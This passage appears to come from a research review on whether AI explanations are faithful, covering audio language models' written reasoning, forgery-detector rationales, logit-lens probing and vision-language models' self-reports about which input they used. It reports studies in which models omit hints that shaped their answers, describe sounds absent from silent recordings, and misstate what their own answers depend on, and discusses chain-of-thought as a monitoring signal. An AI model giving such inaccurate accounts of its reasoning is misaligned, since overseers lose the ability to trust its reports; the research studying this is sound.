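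The colour test would settle whether one explanation is faithful, but a planted shortcut could test CAuSE more generally. Hasić and colleagues trained a classifier on medical images in which a visible hospital marker sometimes indicated the label "abnormal", so they knew where the shortcut was. For the storm question, someone could train one classifier on photographs in which the lack of colour predicts the answer, and another on photographs in which it does not. If CAuSE reports what a classifier relies on, its explanations should mention "black and white" for the first classifier and not for the second, even when both output "yes" for the same photograph.

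## Audio and audio-visual models that write out their reasoning

An audio language model writes its own reasons, whereas CAuSE adds a second model to explain a classifier's label. The audio model takes a recording and a question such as "Which animal is this?", produces a chain of thought, and then answers.

An audio encoder, a network trained on sound, converts the recording into a sequence of vectors, each covering a short stretch of time. The language model receives these vectors along with the words of the question and produces text one word or part of a word at a time. Each new word can depend on the recording, the question and everything written so far, so the model's reasoning is part of its input when it answers.

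People read the text as an explanation partly because the reasons come before the answer and so can at least influence it. The text also names things, whereas listeners have to identify the sound in L-MAC's masks themselves. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes audio researchers presenting written reasoning as a way to make models more interpretable in tasks such as recognising emotions or counting speakers.

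The language model knows a lot about sounds from text alone, so it can write a convincing account of a recording while using little of it. *A Survey of Audio Reasoning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2026) lists such shortcuts, and descriptions of sounds that are not in the recording, among the main obstacles in the field. The *Step-Audio-R1 Technical Report* (2025) attributes the problem to "textual surrogate reasoning", in which a model reasons from something like a transcript or caption instead of the sound's acoustic properties.

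The reasoning therefore needs both input grounding (it should change with the sound) and output dependence (the answer should change with it).

### Changing the recording

Mousavi, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models*, tested both properties in two open models, Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni. They used three benchmarks:

- SAKURA has 500 multiple-choice questions on each of four subjects: animal sounds, spoken language, and speakers' gender and emotion.
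- MMAR has 1,000 questions about sound from real-world videos, many of which need several steps of reasoning.
- MMAU has 1,000 expert-level questions about speech, music and other sounds.

In one test, each model was asked to reason step by step about a recording, then asked again after the recording was changed. Another language model, Mistral Small 3.1, rated how similar the new reasoning was to the original, from 1 (contradictory) to 5 (the same meaning).

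One change added white noise at five levels. Both models were stable until the noise was as strong as the recording, after which their accuracy and the similarity of their reasoning fell sharply. Another change silenced chunks spread over the whole recording. Both models were stable with up to 60% silenced, which is unsurprising for questions about a speaker's gender or an animal that calls repeatedly.

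Total silence is more revealing because the model should report that there is nothing to hear. Qwen2.5-Omni often did so, but Audio Flamingo 3 often described sounds anyway, and its reasoning on MMAU still scored 3.65 for similarity to the original.

| Change to the recording | Model | Animals | Language | Gender | Emotion | MMAR | MMAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% silenced | Audio Flamingo 3 | 4.60 | 4.32 | 4.35 | 4.04 | 3.97 | 4.41 |
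| 20% silenced | Qwen2.5-Omni | 4.68 | 4.62 | 3.89 | 3.45 | 4.01 | 4.45 |
| all silenced | Audio Flamingo 3 | 3.01 | 2.63 | 2.87 | 3.10 | 3.19 | 3.65 |
| all silenced | Qwen2.5-Omni | 2.35 | 2.40 | 2.95 | 2.64 | 2.81 | 3.39 |
| a voice gives a wrong answer | Audio Flamingo 3 | 3.04 | 3.43 | 3.32 | 2.99 | – | – |
| a voice gives a wrong answer | Qwen2.5-Omni | 3.56 | 3.86 | 2.92 | 2.49 | – | – |

Mousavi and colleagues compare Audio Flamingo 3's score of 3.65 on MMAU with Qwen2.5-Omni's 2.35 on animal sounds. On MMAU, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 3.39, only 0.26 lower than Audio Flamingo 3.

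The ratings are also hard to interpret on their own. A judge may rate two pieces of reasoning as similar because they restate the same question, go through the same options and reach the same guess, even if neither uses the sound. A low rating doesn't rule out invented sounds either, because a model that described a dog in the original recording might describe a cow in the silent one. Ratings of reasoning about a different recording with the same question would help, but the study doesn't include them.

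Mousavi and colleagues used a fourth dataset, JASCO, whose clips combine speech with background sounds and whose questions need both. When they silenced one, the models' reasoning shifted towards the other, which is some evidence that the reasoning is grounded in the input. However, the answers got worse in both cases, especially when only speech remained. Mousavi and colleagues suggest that models can invent background details from speech more easily than they can infer anything from background sounds.

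### A voice that gives the wrong answer

Mousavi and colleagues also added a synthetic voice that repeated a wrong answer, no louder than the recording. Audio Flamingo 3's accuracy on animal sounds fell from about 75% to about 25%. Qwen2.5-Omni was somewhat more robust, but its accuracy also fell considerably. The researchers conclude that such models may rely more on language than on the acoustic signal.

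The result for animal sounds supports this well, because adding a voice that says "cat" does not change a recorded bark. The results for the other three subjects are less clear, because the added voice has its own gender, language and tone, so it may change what the recording contains as well as suggest an answer. Even when the voice gave the correct answer, Qwen2.5-Omni's reasoning about emotion scored only 2.88 for similarity.

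The voice is part of the recording, so a model that follows it has used the sound, but not the part the question is about. This differs from describing sounds in a silent recording and would need a different remedy.

### Four edits to the written reasoning

Mousavi and colleagues tested whether the model's answers depend on its written reasoning by editing the reasoning and having the model answer again. They used the same four kinds of edit as Sun and colleagues. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) credits this approach to Lanham and colleagues. Researchers have also applied such edits to driving models. The table applies them to an invented example, "The sound is short and low. It repeats. That fits a bark", which led to the answer "dog".

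| Edit | Edited text | Warning sign | Possible reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| filler text | "Lorem ipsum dolor sit amet" | the answer stays the same | the model needed only the extra computation that comes with writing more text |
| early answering | "The sound is short and low." | the answer stays the same | the model had settled on its answer before it finished reasoning |
| paraphrase | "A brief, deep noise occurs again and again, as when a dog barks." | the answer changes | the exact wording carried information that readers cannot see |
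| inserted mistake | "The sound is long and high", after which the model continues | the answer stays the same | the model did not follow its own stated logic |

Mousavi and colleagues varied the amount of filler in steps of 5%, cut the text from the end, and used a separate language model to write the paraphrases and mistakes. Paraphrasing hardly ever changed the answers. The other three edits changed the answers more often as they affected more of the text. The researchers conclude that the answers generally follow the written reasoning, even though that reasoning is not always faithful to the sound.

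The edits show that the content of the text matters, but perhaps only a small part of it. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, ran similar tests on text-only models that read worked solutions to maths problems. When the solution ended with a line such as "The answer is 24", corrupting its last third lowered the accuracy of a three-billion-parameter Qwen model by 76 percentage points. After only that line was removed, the same corruption lowered accuracy by just 4 points.

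Garcia also added a wrong final line to correct working. Models with three to seven billion parameters gave the wrong answer in 63% to 100% of cases, compared with 30% for a model with 14 billion and about 1% for one with 32 billion. Qwen2.5-Omni comes in versions with three and seven billion parameters, so it falls within the size range that gave the most wrong answers.

Mousavi and colleagues separated the final answer from the reasoning, but reasoning often states the conclusion before the final answer ("so this must be a dog"). Early answering cuts the reasoning from the end, so it removes that sentence first. The answer might then change because the model can no longer copy the conclusion, even if it never used the description of the sound. A better test would alter only the description and keep the conclusion, then do the reverse.

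Editing a model's written reasoning also has the same problem as covering part of a photograph with a grey rectangle. Barez and colleagues point out that the answer may change because the edited text is unlike anything the model would write, not because the missing step mattered.

### When false reasoning has no effect

Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) later found a different result for one of the same models in *Beyond Accuracy*. They gave nine audio models a recording and a question together with false reasoning. Some of the reasoning was random words, and some was well organised but described invented sounds. GPT-4o-audio, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-Omni based their answers on the recording despite the false reasoning. In two other models, R1-AQA and Qwen2-Audio, the reasoning had no effect on the answer.

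It is unclear why Qwen2.5-Omni resisted random words in Li and colleagues' study but changed its answers when Mousavi and colleagues inserted filler. The two studies' prompts may have given the model different opportunities to return to the recording before answering. The results are hard to compare because Li and colleagues used randomly selected examples and sorted the models into categories instead of reporting how often each model changed its answer.

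The studies also interpret an unchanged answer differently. Mousavi and colleagues treat it as a sign that the model does not use its own reasoning. Li and colleagues credit GPT-4o-audio, Gemini and Qwen2.5-Omni with genuine reasoning because they resisted false text, but call the reasoning of R1-AQA and Qwen2-Audio "decoration" because it made no difference. Both interpretations can be right, since a model that uses the audio should reject a false description of it. To distinguish the two explanations, a tester could keep the false reasoning and swap the recording. If the model had rechecked the sound, its answer should now change.

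Li and colleagues also score the quality of written reasoning without human references. One of their six measures compares the sounds named in the reasoning with the recording, and the others mostly assess whether the text is substantial and coherent. In one example, AudSemThinker and Qwen2.5-Omni were given a recording of several people saying "bottle of water" and asked where the sixth speaker came from. AudSemThinker correctly answered India, but its reasoning just repeated that the accent was Indian. Qwen2.5-Omni described the speech in more detail, found no regional accent and answered the United States. Li and colleagues rate Qwen2.5-Omni's reasoning more highly and attribute its error to a gap in knowledge. But its central observation about the sound was wrong, so the score seems to depend more on coherence than on accuracy about the sound.

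### Results for newer models

Two studies from late 2026 include Qwen3-Omni, the successor to Qwen2.5-Omni, among the models they test. Both test answers given without written reasoning, so they show how much the answers depend on sound but not whether the models would explain them faithfully.

In *TRACE*, Morais, Kim and colleagues (2026) built ten-second scenes from separate sounds and asked five models whether a sound occurred, how often it occurred, or in what order the sounds came. They then edited the scenes so that the correct answer changed, for example by removing a sound or swapping two. None of the models changed its answer in more than half of these cases. Qwen3-Omni did so in 45.9% and Audio Flamingo Next, a successor to Audio Flamingo 3, in 22.8%.

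Morais and colleagues also silenced half-second windows and computed a Shapley value for each. For 67% to 73% of the wrong answers, depending on the model, the relevant sound received more credit per second than the clip as a whole. They infer that the models usually find the right evidence but misinterpret it. The share across all answers was almost the same, between 69% and 73%, so using the right part of the recording did little to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. Reasoning that correctly cites "the two barks near the start" could therefore still misdescribe how the model interpreted them. *Tracing Audio Grounding and Answer Selection in Audio LLMs* (2026) similarly distinguishes between making acoustic evidence available inside a model and using it for the final decision.

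Zhang, Li and Du (2026), in *Right Answers, Inconsistent Evidence*, looked for correct answers based on the wrong evidence. They asked eight open models whether a particular sound was present in a mixture, then deleted each sound in turn. They measured the log-probability of "present" minus that of "absent". In one mixture of a creaking door and footsteps, Qwen3-Omni correctly reported the door.

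| Recording | Is the door present? | Score for "present" |
|---|---|---|
| door and footsteps | yes | 3.63 |
| footsteps only | no | 2.87 |
| door only | yes | 0.88 |

Deleting the footsteps lowers the model's score for a door much more than deleting the door does, and the score is higher with no door in the recording than with the door alone. Deleting only the door would still have lowered the score, which would suggest that the answer relied on it. If the model had written "I can hear a door creaking", the sentence would have described the recording correctly but explained the score poorly.

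Such reversals affected 6.3% of 18,911 correct answers. Among answers that stayed correct throughout, the rate rose from 4.9% to 8.4% as the other sounds got louder. The 6.3% is a strict count. In 27.3% of cases, the model still reported the sound after Zhang and colleagues deleted it, though most of these errors would disappear with a different threshold for answering "present".

### Omni-Fake: better reasons, similar verdicts

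Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Omni-Fake*, trained a detector based on Qwen2.5-Omni to identify forged images, audio, video and talking-head clips. It classifies each input as real, partly altered or fully synthetic (only real or fake for talking heads), marks the altered region or interval, and writes a rationale for its verdict.

The model was first trained to imitate example outputs. It was then trained with reinforcement learning, in which it produced several responses to each input and the higher-scoring ones were made more likely. When Li, Huang and colleagues removed the rewards related to explanations, the rationales became much less similar to the reference rationales, while detection hardly changed. They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly shapes the rationales rather than the labels.

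This suggests that rationale quality and verdict accuracy can vary separately. If the detector's verdicts depended on good rationales, worse rationales should have made them less accurate. A user therefore cannot infer from a more convincing rationale that the verdict is more reliable.

The evidence is thin, however. The paper gives no figures for this comparison, and the reward it describes has no term that scores the text:

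$$r = 0.3\,r_{\text{format}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{label}} + 1.0\,r_{\text{region}} + 1.0\,r_{\text{interval}}$$

The format term only checks that the response has the required parts in the required form, so it is unclear which "explanation-related" terms the researchers removed. Their conclusion about labels is also hard to reconcile with their other results, in which adding the full reinforcement-learning stage raised detection accuracy from 88.5% to 92.1% for audio and from 83.4% to 89.8% for video.

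Even with complete figures, the comparison would not prove that the rationales are unfaithful, because it involves two separately trained detectors, and the rationales from either might accurately describe its decisions. Similarity to a reference measures plausibility, as do the ratings from ten experts, who gave the rationales between 4.2 and 4.5 out of 5. A better test would edit one detector's rationale and check whether its verdict changes, or restore the original sound in the altered seconds of a clip and check whether the rationale stops mentioning them.

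*SARA* (2026) compares the written reasoning with the verdict in audio models that detect synthetic speech. When attackers altered the sound, conflict between the reasoning and a wrong verdict increased by 5.3 points for Audio Flamingo 3 and 19.4 for Phi-4-multimodal. Some of the reasoning apparently still described oddities in the sound after the attack had made the verdict wrong. An auditor could use such a conflict as a warning, but it also shows that the models' verdicts do not always follow from their reasoning.

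### Reading words from the middle layers

A model's internal activations might reveal what it used without relying on its written account. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?*, studied Qwen3-Omni as it answered directly, with no written reasoning. They used a method called the logit lens. A language model normally converts the activations of its last layer into a score for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same conversion to an earlier layer:

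$$\text{lens}(h)=\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h)\big)$$

Here $h$ is the activation at one layer and one position in the input, and $W_U$ is the table the model uses to turn its final activations into word scores. The result is a ranking of about 152,000 vocabulary entries. Fan and colleagues looked mainly at middle-layer activations at the positions that hold the recording.

Their main example pairs a clip with the question of which president was forced to resign. Asked to transcribe the clip, the model produced only a meaningless fragment, and its description mentioned politics in general terms. Yet "water" and "gate" ranked first at neighbouring positions, "scandal" ranked first from the earliest layers, and "president" and "Nixon" also reached first place. The model processes its input in order and the question came after the recording, so these positions could not have picked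 up "Nixon" from the answer options.

To check that such words come from the sound, Fan and colleagues kept the question fixed and swapped the recording. Across 140 clips, they measured how often the correct option ranked above the other three in the middle layers, weighting the four option positions equally. The rate was 40.0% with the real recording, 32.2% with another recording of the same general kind and 21.8% with silence. Guessing would give 25%. The sound clearly affects the ranking, but the ranking is far from a reliable way to read the model's answer.

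They also took ten clips for which the model answered correctly only when it had the sound, and copied activations from the run with sound into the run without it. Copying from the early layers restored the correct answer for all ten, copying from the middle layers restored it for nine, and copying from the late layers restored it for none. The model must therefore have used the information from the recording before the late layers.

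However, because this test copies everything in those layers, not just the idea of a scandal, it doesn't show that the model reached "Nixon" by way of "Watergate". To test that, someone would have to suppress only the activations for "scandal" and see whether the answer changed.

Fan and colleagues state several limits. The Nixon clip is the only one in which the name of the answer appeared at the audio positions in this way, and a failed transcription doesn't prove that nobody said "Watergate" in the recording. In a clip about the Kennedy assassination, the model could transcribe "the assassination of President John F.", so finding "assassination" in its middle layers was not evidence that the model had inferred it. The logit lens is also a rough tool, and at most 30% of the audio positions carried a readable concept.

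The study nevertheless suggests that when a chain of thought starts by describing a recording, it may omit details that the model goes on to use. When the model received a recording of a roar, "lion" appeared throughout its middle layers and it answered correctly. When it received only its own written description of the recording, it answered "wolf". Over 1,000 questions, it was 7.6 percentage points more accurate with the sound than with its own description.

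### Whether a chain of thought is an explanation

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is not an explanation unless someone has verified it. They set four conditions for a faithful one: each step must matter to the answer, the answer must depend on the reasoning, the reasoning must include every important cause, and the reasoning must be sound by the standards of the task.

Much of the evidence Barez and colleagues cite concerns text models whose written reasoning omits causes of the answer. In one experiment, researchers put a suggested answer in the prompt. When this hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In another, a model added 36 and 59 partly by recalling sums of similar numbers, but its explanation described the column-by-column method taught at school. Barez and colleagues think such omissions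 occur partly because the network processes many things in parallel, while a text can report only one sequence of steps.

They also used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 chain-of-thought papers from 2024 and 2025. In 21.7% of them, a method or safety argument depended on the reasoning being faithful. The share was 40% among the 35 medical papers.

The best reply, which Barez and colleagues discuss, is that some problems are too hard for a model to solve without writing out intermediate steps. The text is then part of the computation, so the answer depends on it even if it is incomplete. Supporters add that reasoning that reveals only some of the causes can still help a monitor detect bad behaviour. Barez and colleagues accept much of this and recommend continuing to use chains of thought for monitoring, but testing them on each task before treating them as explanations.

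For audio models, the reply is strongest on questions that need several steps, such as many of those in MMAR. It is weaker for naming an animal, which Qwen3-Omni could do without written reasoning. It also covers only the link between the written reasoning and the answer. A model might need its written steps to solve a problem and still begin them with a sound that is not in the recording, as Audio Flamingo 3 did when it described silence.

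For monitoring, a model's reasoning only needs to mention what changed its answer, even if it leaves out much else. The misleading voice could test this by showing whether the reasoning mentions a voice that changed the answer. Mousavi and colleagues measured how much the reasoning changed but did not report how often it mentioned the voice.

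## Vision-language models: which input they say they used

A vision-language model takes both pictures and text, and a user can ask it which of the two its answer came from. The reply is less informative than an explanation such as "because she is riding a wave on a surfboard", but it is much easier to check. These models accept prompts without a picture, so a tester can leave the picture out and run the model again without putting a grey rectangle or blur in its place.

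In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) tested models by having them state what they would answer with one input removed or restored, then running them under that condition.

### Looking back and looking forward

Each item has two inputs, such as a film's plot summary and its poster. Javadov and colleagues ran each model with both inputs and with each one alone, using two prompts every time. The plain prompt asks only for an answer, while the self-report prompt also asks for a report on the inputs in the same response.

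In the test that looks back, the model has both inputs and states what it would have answered from each one alone. A single rule turns these answers into an attribution by keeping every input whose answer matches the joint answer:

$$\delta=\{m\in\{\text{text},\text{image}\}:\ y_m=y_{\text{both}}\}$$

| Text-only answer matches | Image-only answer matches | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | text alone |
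| no | yes | image alone |
| yes | yes | either |
| no | no | both needed |

Javadov and colleagues applied the rule separately to the answers the model predicted it would give and to the answers it gave when they ran it.

In the forward-looking test, the model gets only one input. It answers, states what it would answer if it also had the other input, and chooses "sufficient" to claim that the missing input would not change its answer or "insufficient" to claim that it would. The researchers then supply the missing input and see whether the answer changes. If it changes after the model chose "sufficient", they call this a silent sufficiency failure.

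The film *2001: A Space Odyssey* is one of their items. The answers below are invented and, for simplicity, are the same for both prompts.

| Inputs | Genres the model gives | Claims in the self-report |
|---|---|---|
| plot and poster | adventure, sci-fi | plot alone: adventure, sci-fi; poster alone: sci-fi |
| plot only | mystery, sci-fi | with the poster: mystery, sci-fi; sufficient |
| poster only | sci-fi | with the plot: adventure, sci-fi; insufficient |

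The model's later explanation is that the plot alone would have produced the joint answer and the poster alone would not, so its stated attribution is "text alone". But the plot alone produces "mystery, sci-fi" and the poster alone produces "sci-fi". Neither matches the joint answer, so the actual attribution is "both needed".

Given only the plot, the model predicts that adding the poster won't change its answer, but the poster replaces "mystery" with "adventure". This is a silent sufficiency failure. Given only the poster, the model correctly predicts that adding the plot will change its answer. The dataset lists the film as adventure, mystery and sci-fi, but the scoring doesn't use these genres. A claim passes if it matches what the model does, even when the model's answer is wrong.

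### Ten models on four tasks

Javadov and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and eight open models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families. They used four tasks:

- **Film genres:** 300 films with 625 plot summaries. The model picks any number of 23 genres, and the more informative input varies from film to film.
- **Parity:** 384 mathematical functions, each given as a formula and a graph. The model says whether the function is even, odd or neither.
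- **Maximum flow:** 128 networks, each given as a table of capacities and a drawing. The model works out how much can flow from one point to another.
- **Driving:** 55 multiple-choice questions about a scene filmed by six cameras. The two inputs are sets of three camera views, divided without regard to the answer.

Ten models, four tasks and two choices of missing input give 80 settings. In 78 of them, restoring the missing input changed answers more often than the model had predicted. In the other two, it changed no answers. The table shows medians across the 20 settings for each task.

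| Task | Predicted change | Actual change | Inputs flagged as insufficient | Flagged inputs whose answer changed | Changed answers that had been flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film genres | 9.6% | 70.1% | 11.6% | 77.6% | 13.9% |
| Parity | 0.0% | 7.4% | 0.1% | 29.4% | 0.0% |
| Maximum flow | 0.0% | 34.4% | 0.0% | 100% | 0.0% |
| Driving | 1.8% | 28.7% | 16.5% | 100% | 58.6% |

The narrators in the dementia study guessed how a separate model would respond to a missing test. These models were predicting their own answers, yet they still missed most of the changes on films. Javadov and colleagues describe the flags as precise but too rare. That fits driving, where flagged answers changed far more often than answers in general, but it fits films less well. About 70% of all film answers changed, so flags placed at random would have been almost as precise. The 100% precision for maximum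 flow is based on very few flags.

The models also overstated what a single input could do in their retrospective reports. For driving, "first input" and "second input" in the table mean the two sets of camera views.

| Attribution | Films: claimed | Films: actual | Maximum flow: claimed | Maximum flow: actual | Driving: claimed | Driving: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| first input alone (text) | 48.8% | 25.5% | 6.5% | 28.7% | 30.4% | 21.6% |
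| second input alone (image) | 8.3% | 16.9% | 3.1% | 5.8% | 27.2% | 14.3% |
| either | 28.6% | 19.6% | 88.3% | 54.6% | 41.3% | 59.3% |
| both needed | 14.3% | 38.0% | 2.1% | 10.9% | 1.1% | 4.9% |

These are overall shares, which could match even if the claims were wrong for individual films. For the two small Gemma models with item-by-item figures, the claimed and actual attributions agreed on about 42% of film items and 27% of maximum-flow items.

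In the maximum-flow task, the table and the drawing contain the same information, so "either" is a correct statement about the problem. But nine of the ten models were more accurate with the table than with the drawing, often by a wide margin. A model that claims the drawing would have led to the same answer may therefore be wrong about its own ability to read the drawing.

The driving questions come with a human annotation of the camera view that supports the answer. When a model said it had used a single set of cameras, that set was the annotated one 97.3% of the time. When its answers indicated that it had relied on a single set, that set was the annotated one only 86.9% of the time. The models' claims therefore matched the human annotations more often than their behaviour did, as would be expected if their explanations were plausible but unfaithful. The comparison is loose because the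 two percentages cover different questions. The annotated view also faced forwards in 48 of the 52 annotated questions, so a model could often have matched the annotation by naming whichever set included the front camera.

### How much of the gap comes from the test

The self-report prompt included an instruction to repeat the original answer if the missing input would add nothing, and described this as the expected answer. A model could have predicted no change just by following this cue. Javadov and colleagues tried four other wordings on the largest Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models without a mixture-of-experts design. Removing the cue alone raised the median predicted change on films from 10.3% to 32.0%, against an actual change of 68.8%. Going by these medians, the cue accounts for more than a third of the gap between predicted and actual change on films for these two models.

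It does not account for the rest. Actual change still exceeded predicted change in 52 of the 64 reworded settings and equalled it in eight. In the other four, actual change was lower by at most 6.9 percentage points. On maximum flow, the two models predicted no change under any wording.

A more serious problem is that the prompt itself changes the answers. When the open models had the same single input for a film, switching between the plain and self-report prompts changed a median of 59.8% of their answers. The main comparison uses one prompt before the input changes and the other after, so some of the measured change comes from the prompt. With the plain prompt both before and after, the median change on films was 60.6%, still far above the 8.8% that these models predicted.

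Even this comparison doesn't show why the answers changed. The poster's content may have changed them, but if a new prompt can alter the list of genres this often, adding any picture might do so too. Javadov and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate these two effects. The claim "the poster would not change my answer" is false in either case, but a model that responds to the poster's content needs a better account of its evidence, while one that responds to any added input needs more stable answers. Adding the poster of an unrelated film would show how much change to expect from any extra picture.

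The scoring rule also makes the models' answers about films look less stable, because adding or dropping one genre counts as a change. When the researchers counted two lists as the same if they shared at least three quarters of their combined genres, the open models' median change fell from 72.1% to 62.9%. With a threshold of one half, it fell to 22.1%, and predicted change fell to 0.4%. Many of the changes on films are therefore partial, though the gap has the same direction in every setting.

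*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on language models, argues that tests of self-explanations should not treat a single run as definitive, because the same model can give different answers and explanations for the same input. Javadov and colleagues used one response per prompt for the open models and always took the most probable next word. This removes deliberate randomness but does not show how stable each answer is. The position paper also says that asking for an explanation can make a model's predictions worse. In Javadov and colleagues' tests, it lowered the open models' scores by a median of 3.6 points, and by 18.4 points on maximum flow with both inputs.

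The main runs also had extended reasoning switched off, because long reasoning often used up the output limit before the model answered. Javadov and colleagues repeated the test with reasoning on two small Gemma 4 models, and the gap remained in all 16 settings. However, when given only the poster, one model flagged 56.7% of inputs as insufficient with reasoning, up from 5.9% without it, and the other flagged 39.3%, up from 15.2%. Reasoning might therefore help larger models more, which the study did not test. The driving results need the most caution because there were only 55 questions, so a single answer changes a result by 1.8 percentage points.

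### Comparing what went into the answer and the explanation

An earlier measure, CC-SHAP, compares the parts of the input a model uses when it answers with those it uses when it explains the answer. Parcalabescu and Frank introduced it for text models in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, then applied it to four vision-language models in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?* (2024).

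CC-SHAP estimates a Shapley value $\phi_j^t$ for the effect of each input part $j$, a piece of text or a patch of the image, on the probability of each output word $t$. It divides by the total size of the effects, so that different output words are comparable, and averages over the $T$ output words:

$$r_j^t=\frac{\phi_j^t}{\sum_i|\phi_i^t|},\qquad c_j=\frac{1}{T}\sum_t r_j^t$$

This gives one list of contributions for the answer and another for the explanation. The score is their cosine similarity:

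$$\text{CC-SHAP}=\cos\big(c^{\text{answer}},\,c^{\text{explanation}}\big)$$

The score is 1 if the two lists of contributions have the same proportions, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. For example, a model might answer "Is the road wet?" mostly from the question, with contributions of 0.1 from the photograph, 0.3 from "road" and 0.6 from "wet". If its explanation comes mostly from the photograph, with contributions of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the score is 0.38.

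Parcalabescu and Frank found a milder shift in the same direction in all four models. The image contributed more to the explanation than to the answer, but the text still contributed most to both. The table shows their results for 100 questions about photographs, where the models gave the answer before the explanation. The text share is the text's part of the total contribution, ignoring plus and minus signs.

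| Model | Text share of answer | Text share of explanation | CC-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 87% | 63% | 0.22 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 97% | 69% | −0.07 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 89% | 84% | 0.12 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 85% | 83% | 0.43 |

On a second benchmark, where models had to pick the true caption from a pair, the three older models scored slightly below zero on average and mPLUG-Owl3 scored 0.12. Parcalabescu and Frank ask why a model would make little use of the image when answering but then rely on it to explain the answer. The model may be rationalising, or it may need the image more for the explanation because a sentence about wet tarmac has to describe the road, while "yes" doesn't describe anything.

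All four models date from 2023 and 2024 and have about seven billion parameters, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest. The measure takes 7 to 25 minutes per example on the hardware used, because it has to run the model many times.

### Self-consistency or faithfulness

Parcalabescu and Frank think CC-SHAP measures only self-consistency, meaning whether a model's outputs fit together, and not faithfulness. They say the same of tests that insert words into an input or edit a chain of thought. A model could produce its answers and its explanations through separate internal processes that happen to agree. Its explanation would then pass the test without describing how it reached the answer.

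Parcalabescu and Frank also point out that the tests disagree widely. When they ran eight existing tests and CC-SHAP on 11 text models, the share of explanations that passed for one LLaMA 2 model on one task ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test. On free-form questions about photographs, the tests that edit the chain of thought gave scores of almost exactly 0% or 100%, probably because the wording of a free-form answer nearly always changes after an edit. A changed answer counts as a pass when the edit cuts the reasoning short, but as a failure when the edit paraphrases it. In one case, the answer placed a horse "on the sidewalk" before an edit and at a "city intersection" after it, and Parcalabescu and Frank could not tell whether these were the same place.

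They treat self-consistency as necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. It is doubtful that self-consistency as CC-SHAP measures it is even necessary. A model that ignored a photograph when answering might truthfully write, "The photograph shows a wet road, but I would have said yes without it." The model would need the photograph to write that sentence, even though it didn't use it to answer, so an honest explanation could get a low score.

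Javadov and colleagues accept that their test reveals nothing about internal computation, but argue that behaviour can grade the claims they test because those claims are about behaviour. This is right for "my answer would be the same without the poster", since running the model without the poster shows whether it is true. But behaviour can't always verify a claim like "I relied on the plot". If the plot and the poster each lead to the same answer, the model might have used either or both when it had the two together, and the rule can only return "either". The argument therefore covers what the models were literally asked to state, but not everything a reader might take "text alone" to mean.

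According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, it remains unclear whether current measures capture faithfulness, self-consistency or something narrower. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) had already applied self-consistency checks to text models and found that the results depended heavily on the model and dataset. It concluded that there is no reason to trust free-form explanations more when these checks cannot be applied to them.

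### Which words come from the picture

Javadov and colleagues treat each input as a whole. Finer methods try to identify which parts of a picture led a model to write a particular word. *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduced one such method, EAGLE, which needs only the probabilities that the model gives to its words.

EAGLE divides the picture into about 64 regions. For a chosen word $w$ and a set of regions $S$ from the full picture $V$, it computes

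$$F(S)=p(w\mid S)+\big(1-p(w\mid V\setminus S)\big)$$

The first term is high if the regions in $S$ are enough for the model to write the word. The second is high if the model no longer writes the word when those regions are missing. The prompt and the words already written stay the same. EAGLE starts with no regions and repeatedly adds the one that raises $F$ most, so ranking all 64 takes 2,080 evaluations of $F$. To explain several words at once, it adds up their scores.

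It then follows the word's probability as the regions return in that order. If $p_r$ is the probability with the first $r$ regions, the word's influence score is

$$I=\sum_r\big(p_r-\min_j p_j\big)$$

A high score means the word depends on the picture, and a low score means it follows from the text. For example, with four regions instead of 64, the word "cat" in the caption "A cat is perched on a banana tree with green bananas" scores 2.0 if its probability goes from 0.2 to 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9. The word "on" scores close to zero if its probability stays between 0.95 and 0.96.

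The score does not identify which earlier words mattered, and it can miss indirect effects. After writing "banana tree with green", the model may be able to predict "bananas" with little information from the picture, even though the picture may be why it wrote "banana" earlier. The minimum also covers only versions with at least one region. If a single region makes "cat" very likely, the probability stays high from the first step and the score is near zero, even if "cat" would be unlikely without any picture.

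Chen and colleagues compared EAGLE with three other methods on object words in captions. With the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, EAGLE scored 0.81 on insertion, where higher is better, against 0.58 for the best alternative. On deletion, where lower is better, it scored 0.21 against 0.32. Its highest point fell inside the box around the named object 78% of the time, against 67%.

The insertion and deletion scores partly measure what EAGLE optimises, as with L-MAC's scores for sound. When Chen and colleagues kept only the first term of $F$ for whole captions, insertion stayed almost the same and deletion got clearly worse. Keeping only the second term did the reverse. EAGLE is also slow, taking about seven minutes for an explanation that another method produced in five seconds.

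Better evidence comes from using the regions to correct mistakes. When InternVL3.5 failed to recognise a spoon partly hidden by a fork, EAGLE identified the head of the fork as the obstacle, and the model recognised the spoon once that region was removed. This shows that the region affected the answer, though removing it also gave the model an unnatural picture.

When applied to a written justification, EAGLE explains why the model wrote that reason, not why it made its decision. If a model says that a man is happy "because he is smiling", EAGLE can show that the man's mouth in the image led the model to write "smiling". Finding out whether the mouth also led to "happy" would require applying EAGLE to that word too.

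### What self-explanations add for an observer

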